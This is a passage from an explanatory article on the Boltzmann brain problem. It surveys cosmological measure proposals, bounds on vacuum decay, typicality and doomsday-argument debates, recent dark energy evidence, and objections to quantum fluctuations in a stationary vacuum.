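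In the pocket-based measure, cosmologists first work out how common each kind of bubble universe is, then multiply by the number of observers in a fixed comoving volume inside it. Boltzmann brains make that number of observers infinite. In *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse*, Vilenkin (2006) suggested leaving brains out of this count and treating each one as a separate vacuum fluctuation, like the formation of a bubble. Each fluctuation is then weighted by the number of observers it gives rise to. The weight is one for a lone brain and infinite for a bubble like ours, so brains make up a vanishing share of the total however long the vacuum lasts.

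Vilenkin's distinction has a physical basis, because brains and bubbles both form at a constant rate in empty space while ordinary observers do not. But Bousso and colleagues thought the change looked ad hoc because it repaired a rule that had already failed. Vilenkin also noted that the calculation assumes bubbles never collide.

### Using expansion as the clock

De Simone, Linde, Vilenkin and colleagues examined another rule, the scale-factor cutoff, which measures time by how much space has stretched. If distances in a region have grown by a factor $a$, its scale-factor time is $t = \ln a$. Cosmologists picture dust scattered evenly through an early patch of space and thinning out as the patch expands. They stop counting observers in each place when the dust there has thinned to a chosen density, then see what ratio the counts approach as they lower that density towards zero.

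The simplest model has three vacua. A high-energy vacuum F decays into I, where observers can live, and I decays into B, where everything ends. On this clock every vacuum expands at the same rate, so volume grows as $e^{3t}$. Regions of I that formed one unit of time earlier are fewer by a factor of $e^3$, but each has since grown by the same factor. At the cutoff, regions of every age therefore occupy equal volumes, apart from what decay has removed. If F decays much more slowly than I, the total volume of I is proportional to

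$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\kappa_I\tau}\,d\tau = \frac{1}{\kappa_I},$$

where $\tau$ is the age of a region and $\kappa_I$ is the decay rate of I. Boltzmann brains form throughout this volume at a rate $\kappa_{BB}$, while ordinary observers appear only in the period after a region forms. So

$$\frac{N_{BB}}{N_{OO}} \sim \frac{\kappa_{BB}}{\kappa_I}.$$

De Simone and colleagues leave out the density of ordinary observers and every other factor smaller than about $e^{10^{14}}$, because the exponents in $\kappa_{BB}$ are much larger.

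Both rates are per horizon volume per expansion time. In these units, Page's minimum decay rate is exactly 3, because decay has to keep pace with volume, which grows as $e^{3t}$. Under the present rule, decay only has to be faster than the formation of brains. This is essentially the condition that Bousso and Freivogel found, but it does not require a theory of how the universe began.

It does require something of the other vacua. In the three-vacuum model, if F decays faster than I, the supply of young regions dries up and Boltzmann brains win after all. A more realistic landscape avoids this, because rare jumps upward from a very long-lived "dominant" vacuum, which holds most of the volume, keep replenishing F. For such a landscape De Simone and colleagues arrive at two conditions:

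- Every vacuum that can produce Boltzmann brains must decay faster than it produces them.
- The dominant vacuum must produce brains more slowly than it jumps upward. Such jumps are so rare that in practice it must produce none, perhaps because its physics does not permit complex structures.

These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary, since a vacuum that breaks them might contribute too few Boltzmann brains to matter. Still, the Boltzmann brains from just one such vacuum among $10^{500}$ could outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse.

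How fast the other vacua must decay depends on what counts as a brain and on the size of the horizon, because a smaller horizon has a higher temperature. The table lists values of $x$, where brains form at a rate of about $e^{-x}$. The value for our universe comes from the calculation above, and the others come from De Simone and colleagues.

| What forms | Horizon radius | $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| A solar system with evolved observers | $10^{12}$ metres | $10^{85}$ |
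| A one-kilogram brain in our universe | $1.5\times10^{26}$ metres | $10^{69}$ |
| A human brain that tidal forces would not disable | $10^{8}$ metres | $10^{51}$ |
| A brain's information, held in a hot gas | about the size of the gas | $10^{21}$ |
| A computer at the theoretical limit of information storage | about the size of the computer | $10^{16}$ |

De Simone and colleagues doubt that any real device could reach the last figure. If one could, some vacua would have to decay within about $e^{10^{16}}$ expansion times.

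Freivogel and Lippert (2008), in *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space*, checked whether string theory vacua decay soon enough. They put the required lifetime at less than $e^{10^{40\pm20}}$ expansion times. They found that the KKLT vacua, a well-known family of string theory solutions with a positive cosmological constant, never last longer than about $e^{10^{22}}$ expansion times. This holds even when supersymmetry, a symmetry between two classes of particle, is very nearly exact. Supersymmetry protects a vacuum from decay, but in this family the same mechanism also makes the wall of a decay bubble easier to form, and the two effects cancel.

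That is short enough to prevent human-like brains from dominating the count of observers, though not necessarily the most efficient computers in the table. The evidence also comes from only one small part of the landscape. The figure depends on the largest value that a certain geometrical quantity can take, which they assumed to be about the largest yet found, and the solutions are only marginally under mathematical control. *Vacua Morghulis* (2016) extends the idea by conjecturing that all de Sitter vacua with large horizons decay through processes that do not depend on gravity. Even if that is true, they might not decay before brains form.

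### Averaging over spacetime

With the causal diamond or the scale-factor cutoff, our universe can last far longer than 20 billion years. Page looked in 2009 for a rule that would do the opposite and make fast decay likely. Instead of adding up the observations in each possible history of the universe, he proposed dividing them by the history's total 4-volume. The weight of an observation $j$ is then

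$$p_j = \sum_h P(h)\,\frac{N_j(h)}{V_4(h)},$$

where $P(h)$ is the quantum probability of history $h$, $N_j(h)$ is the number of times the observation occurs in it, and $V_4(h)$ is its 4-volume.

Page compared two histories. One lasts so long that nearly all its observers are Boltzmann brains, so its density of observers is about $e^{-10^{42}}$ per unit of 4-volume. The other resembles our universe but ends after 28 billion years. It has $10^{11}$ human observers in a 4-volume 14 billion light-years on each side, which gives a density of about $e^{-536}$ in Planck units. The short history dominates unless the long one is more probable by a factor of roughly $e^{10^{42}}$.

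This rule would explain the fine-tuning that had troubled Page from the start. Decay rates in the narrow range he needs may be rare, but the histories that contain them would get such large weights that the rarity would hardly matter. The rule would also help answer the objection about other vacua, because a history in which any vacuum lasts too long has an enormous 4-volume and so gets very little weight.

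Page was still "rather sceptical" of the proposal and feared that it "may be nonsense". Quantum theory normally gives probabilities for the state of things at a given time, not for entire histories. One approach does assign probabilities to histories, but only after physicists have chosen which set of histories to consider, and Page knew of no principle for choosing that set.

Page's other doubt concerned the sign of the cosmological constant. If it were slightly negative, the universe would collapse without needing a finely tuned decay rate. Averaging over 4-volume should therefore favour a negative value, and Page admitted that he would have predicted one before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The measured value is positive, which is fairly direct evidence against the rule unless something else excludes negative values.

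Page's later proposals do not require the universe to decay. In *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology* (2010), he takes the average density of observations across space at each moment and multiplies it by $1/(1+t^2)$, with time $t$ in Planck units. Averaging over space removes the effect of the universe's exponential growth, and the factor $1/(1+t^2)$ keeps the total finite over an infinite future. With the densities from his 2009 example, a rough calculation gives ordinary observers about $e^{10^{42}}$ times the weight of Boltzmann brains, even if the universe lasts forever. However, this function of time is arbitrary. *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures* (2014) avoids it by using averages over spacetime, which also suppress Boltzmann brains but require a more complicated procedure.

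Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still calls the measure problem unsolved. Some researchers have recently tried to avoid it by changing which observers there are to count. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) describes a universe that repeats exactly, in which small fluctuations are relatively rarer than the usual argument implies, so typical observers arise after a big bang.

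Others question whether such a count should decide anything. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that a physical description of how many observers of each kind exist does not by itself determine how confident you should be that you are an ordinary one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that observers who begin with a suitable general preference for simple explanations will regard themselves as ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists would then have no reason to reject a theory for containing too many Boltzmann brains, or to infer that the vacuum must decay to prevent them.

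## The link to the doomsday argument, and objections to the other premises

Page called his reasoning "a variant of the doomsday argument", an older and much disputed case for expecting humanity to end soon. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie based that argument on our birth rank, our place in the order of all human births. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If we treat our rank as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be, that rank is 1,000 times more likely under the smaller total. Someone who initially thought the two totals equally likely should then be almost certain that humanity will end early.

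Both Page's argument and the doomsday argument count later observers against a theory, but Page relies on how orderly our observations are, while the doomsday argument relies on how early we exist. If Boltzmann brains had experiences as orderly as ours, a theory with a long-lived universe would predict orderly observations as strongly as one with a short-lived universe, and Page's argument would fail. The doomsday argument would still apply because we would still be suspiciously early. Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument also counts against a future in which human descendants flourish for a trillion years. Page's argument does not, since those descendants would see an orderly world too. Page does use our position in time to set an upper limit on the decay rate, and that part of his reasoning is closer to the doomsday argument.

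A standard reply to the doomsday argument, called the self-indication assumption, is that a theory with more people in it was more likely to include us. If a theory's prior probability is proportional to its number of observers, the theory with the larger population gains a factor of 1,000, exactly what it loses through our birth rank. Carroll points out that this weighting would also cancel the penalty on universes full of Boltzmann brains.

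Weighting each theory by its number of observations can even reverse the penalty. Multiplying the number of observations, $N_o + N_B$, by the chance that one of them is orderly gives $N_o + fN_B$, the number of orderly observations. In the earlier example this is 1,000 for Short and 1,001,000 for Long, so someone who otherwise thought the theories equally plausible would favour Long by about 1,000 to 1.

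The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated a problem with this reply by imagining a "presumptuous philosopher" who compares two theories, neither of which predicts any Boltzmann brains. One theory predicts far more ordinary observers, so the philosopher declares it almost certainly true before anyone has done an experiment. Carroll therefore leaves out the weighting by number of observers. It would be even harder to defend in Page's case, where one theory predicts infinitely many observers and would be favored whatever the evidence.

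### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, argue that assuming typicality is presumptuous. They imagine one theory that predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and another that predicts none. Jupiter is so large that these Jovians would greatly outnumber us. If we assume we are typical, we can conclude without looking that they don't exist. Carroll calculates that if the theories start out equally probable and the first predicts a trillion Jovians, our being human cuts the probability that they exist from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

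Hartle and Srednicki trace the mistake to the likelihood. Let $H^*$ be the known number of humans (6.57 billion when they wrote) and $J$ the unknown number of Jovians. Since nobody has counted the Jovians, the probability that theory $T$ gives to our data is a sum over every possible value of $J$:

$$P(D|T) = \sum_{J=0}^{\infty} P(H^*, J|T).$$

Someone who assumes typicality adds the chance that a randomly chosen intelligent being would be human:

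$$P(D|T) = \sum_{J=0}^{\infty} \frac{H^*}{H^*+J}\,P(H^*, J|T).$$

The extra factor would be correct if somebody had picked one intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found it to be human, but nobody did. Hartle and Srednicki point out that it would plainly be wrong to square the factor because both of them are human. They call the mistake of reasoning as if such a random selection had happened the selection fallacy. If they are right, Boltzmann brains whose data differ from ours have no bearing on which cosmology is true, however many there are.

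Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agreed that no selection had taken place, but thought we should calculate as though it had. He requires a theory's probabilities for all possible observations to add up to one. Suppose a theory predicts one region where an observer sees $D_1$ and 999 regions where observers see $D_2$. Both observations certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to two. But each observer sees only one of them, so Page gives $D_1$ a probability of 0.001 and $D_2$ a probability of 0.999. He compares this with the many-worlds version of quantum theory, where every outcome occurs in some branch, yet physicists calculate as if one were selected.

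Page's rule does not by itself establish typicality, because unequal weights such as 0.9 and 0.1 also add up to one. He gets his figures by giving every region equal weight, which he considers reasonable if nothing else important distinguishes the observers. His approach still counts our being human as evidence against a theory that predicts Jovians, although he allows that a theory with a high enough prior probability can survive this penalty.

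Bousso and colleagues defended typicality with an example from ordinary science. Two theories disagree about the spin of an electron. The first gives "up" a tiny probability $\epsilon$, and the second gives "down" the same tiny probability. One measurement should be enough to reject one of them. But if the universe contains $L$ laboratories doing this experiment, the probability that at least one of them gets the unlikely result is

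$$1-(1-\epsilon)^L.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and a billion laboratories, this probability is practically one. Both theories then predict that "up" and "down" each occur somewhere, so neither result counts against either theory. Experimenters would have to know how many laboratories exist elsewhere before they could learn anything from their own, and building a second laboratory would make the results of the first less conclusive.

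### Testing a theory together with our place in it

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, accepted that every analysis of a laboratory experiment tacitly assumes some kind of typicality. They proposed stating that assumption openly and testing it together with the theory. If a theory $T$ predicts many copies of our data at different locations, it cannot tell us which copy we are. One must add a list of probabilities $\xi_A$, the chance that we are copy $A$, which they call the xerographic distribution. The probability that we will next observe $q$ is then

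$$P(q|T,\xi) = \sum_A \xi_A\,P(q \text{ at } A|T).$$

Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, apply this to a universe where one ordinary observer and a great many Boltzmann brains all have our data. If we assume we are equally likely to be any of them, the theory predicts that our orderly experience is about to fall apart, which is the failed prediction De Simone and colleagues described. If we instead assign zero probability to our being a Boltzmann brain, the theory correctly predicts that the next few seconds will be much like the last.

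The observation therefore refutes the combination of equal weights and a long-lived universe, but it doesn't show which assumption to give up. Page keeps the equal weights and gives up the long-lived universe. Srednicki and Hartle are willing to do the opposite, in which case nothing follows about vacuum decay. They can do this without undermining laboratory science because nothing physical sets our laboratory apart from the others, whereas ordinary observers differ from Boltzmann brains in whether their memories match real events.

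Carroll replies that this "seems like cheating". An observer can't check whether her memories are accurate, so a distribution that favours accurate memories relies on information that nobody has. Srednicki and Hartle call it a working assumption that underlies all of science.

### Can a future decay matter to present evidence?

The physicist Jacques Distler objected to the whole line of reasoning in his blog post *Zombies* (2013). He was criticizing Boddy and Carroll's suggestion about the Higgs field, but his objection applies equally to Page's argument. He asked how a decay that may happen billions of years from now could affect anything we measure today, and he dismissed the doomsday argument as the same mistake.

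If this objection is that Page's argument requires backward causation, it misreads the argument. Page uses present observations to judge which theory is true, and each theory has consequences for the future. The decay rate is a property the vacuum already has. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses a disease from today's symptoms may learn how it will progress, but the later stages don't cause the symptoms.

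The complaint does point to something odd, though. Unlike a disease, which causes symptoms, a decay rate near Page's minimum has no effect on anything we measure. Two theories that differ only in that rate predict practically the same stars and laboratory results here and now. Their likelihoods differ only because of the assumption about which observers we might have been, so Distler's objection is only as strong as Hartle and Srednicki's.

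Distler also gave a calculation. Start with a probability $1-\delta$ that you are a Boltzmann brain, where $\delta$ is tiny, and let $\epsilon$ be the chance that such a brain lasts another microsecond. If you are still there after $n$ microseconds, the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain has become

$$P_n = \frac{\epsilon^n(1-\delta)}{\delta+\epsilon^n(1-\delta)}.$$

For example, it drops to about $10^{-10}$ after 11 microseconds if $\delta = 10^{-100}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$. Distler concluded that people who reason correctly soon stop worrying about being Boltzmann brains, and that they can't use the issue to choose a cosmology.

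Srednicki answered in the comments that the second conclusion doesn't follow. The formula is for working out who you are if the theory is true. To compare theories, you need the probability of your survival under each one, which is the formula's denominator. In the example it is about $10^{-100}$, compared with nearly one in a universe without Boltzmann brains. The evidence therefore weighs heavily against the theory unless you drop the equal weights. Srednicki leaned towards dropping them, but found no compelling argument either way.

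### Cognitive instability

Carroll accepts the lesson of the Jovians but still rejects universes dominated by Boltzmann brains. He proposes that we treat ourselves as a random draw only from observers who have exactly the same data as we do. This excludes Jovians, whose data differ from ours, but not Boltzmann brains, because vast numbers of fluctuations would share our exact memories and surroundings.

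Carroll argues that looking again at the sky doesn't settle whether we are fluctuations, because most observers who remember looking and finding everything in order would be fluctuations too. Their knowledge of physics would also have formed by chance, including their knowledge of the measurements that led them to believe in an endless fluctuating universe. Anyone who accepts such a theory must therefore conclude that they have no good reason to accept it. Carroll calls these theories cognitively unstable and gives them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

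This argument assumes that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who have the same data as us. Without that assumption, someone could believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains while assuming that she isn't one. The assumption is weaker than requiring us to be typical of all observers, and the argument needs no estimate of how many Boltzmann brains have orderly experiences.

Carroll admits that a cognitively unstable theory could be true. He rejects such theories because believing them would undermine all reasoning, not because he has evidence against them. His argument is a good reason to look for a better theory, but a weaker reason to expect the vacuum to decay.

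Carroll's argument also does not give a decay time. It requires only that fluctuations not dominate among observers with our data, and how soon the vacuum must decay to ensure this depends on the rule for counting observers. Carroll's minimum decay rate, about one bubble per Hubble volume (a region roughly $10^{10}$ light-years across) per Hubble time, is close to Page's threshold because both come from comparing the rate of decay with the rate of expansion. Counting only observers within a causal diamond would allow a far later decay.

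### If dark energy weakens

Page's calculation also assumes that exponential expansion continues. He acknowledged that it might not, because dark energy might come from a field that is slowly losing energy, like a ball rolling down a very gentle slope. He objected that this needs its own fine-tuning, because the existence of observers may explain why the field's energy is so small but not why the slope is so gentle.

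Astronomers now have some evidence for weakening. They describe dark energy by $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly $-1$ for a cosmological constant. To look for changes they usually fit

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona traces the history of expansion through a characteristic spacing in the distribution of galaxies. Its 2025 results covered 14 million galaxies. Combined with the cosmic background radiation and a catalogue of exploding stars, they differed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 standard deviations, according to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), which still finds the evidence convincing.

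Other analyses give lower figures. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds data from the South Pole Telescope, reports a preference of less than 3 standard deviations with two of the three main supernova catalogues. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) combines all three and finds 3.15 standard deviations, or 3.07 if the published measurement errors are somewhat wrong. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds that DESI's own data differ from a cosmological constant by only 1.4 standard deviations, so most of the evidence comes from combining data sets.

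The preference for dark energy that changes over time comes from combining several data sets, so it is sensitive to errors in any one of them. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) assumes that electrons scattered more of the cosmic background radiation on its way to us than cosmologists usually estimate. Under that assumption, the preference falls below 2 standard deviations, even with supernova data included. A cosmological constant remains possible, but Page's premise is less secure than it was in 2006.

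The consequences for his limit depend on how dark energy changes in the future, which a formula fitted to past data can't establish. If it settles at a lower constant value, his argument still holds, but the universe could last longer. Halving the final expansion rate would divide the minimum decay rate by 16 and roughly double the half-life.

If dark energy fades away entirely, the change is far greater, because volume then grows only as a power of time. The past light cone's 4-volume, $V_4$, grows as $t^4$, so the chance of survival, $e^{-AV_4}$, eventually falls faster than the volume grows. Any constant decay rate $A$ above zero therefore keeps the total 4-volume finite. By a rough calculation, decay through the Higgs field after $10^{161}$ years would still come soon enough, since Boltzmann brains would need about $e^{10^{42}}$ years to outnumber ordinary observers, even at Page's higher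 rate of formation.

Without any decay, Boltzmann brains would still eventually outnumber ordinary observers. Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, makes this point about observers that form through quantum uncertainty, which requires no heat from a horizon. Only an end to the expansion would remove the problem completely. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a "Big Crunch", in which the universe collapses, as a remote possibility raised by some of the new data.

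### Whether undisturbed space produces brains at all

Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack questioned the premise that a cold, empty universe fluctuates as the argument requires. In Carroll's summary, once matter has thinned out, each region inside a horizon settles into the de Sitter vacuum, a stationary quantum state, meaning one that doesn't change with time. A detector placed there would register heat and click at random, but it would also disturb the vacuum, which otherwise contains no detectors or other disturbances.

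An electron in an undisturbed atom is similar. Repeated measurements find it in different places, but its state doesn't change between measurements. On this view, "fluctuation" can mean either the spread of possible measurement results or a real event in which entropy falls. A Boltzmann brain would have to be an event of the second kind, and no such events happen in a stationary state.

If Boddy, Carroll and Pollack are right, the rate of brain formation in the final vacuum is zero and Page's argument fails. Their objection applies especially to his estimates, which use vacuum fluctuations instead of thermal ones. He also can't easily reject their framework, because they argue within the many-worlds version of quantum theory, which he favours.

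In one reply Carroll reports, Seth Lloyd showed that physicists can divide even a stationary state into consistent histories in which all sorts of things happen. If appearing in such a history is enough to make something real, Boltzmann brains are nearly unavoidable, even in empty space with no cosmological constant and no temperature. In another, Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel pointed out that a region that looks stationary when described alone can still contain changing observers, if its links to the outside record what they do. Carroll doubts that ordinary cosmic evolution produces such a state, but thinks both replies deserve further study.

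Gravity raises another difficulty. If Dyson, Kleban and Susskind were right to treat the space inside the horizon as a closed system with finite entropy, that space has only a finite number of independent quantum states and can never settle completely into a stationary one. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack can avoid this problem if the full theory also includes a vacuum with no cosmological constant, which would make the number of states infinite. String theory may well provide such a vacuum, but Carroll still calls what happens inside a stationary quantum state "murky".
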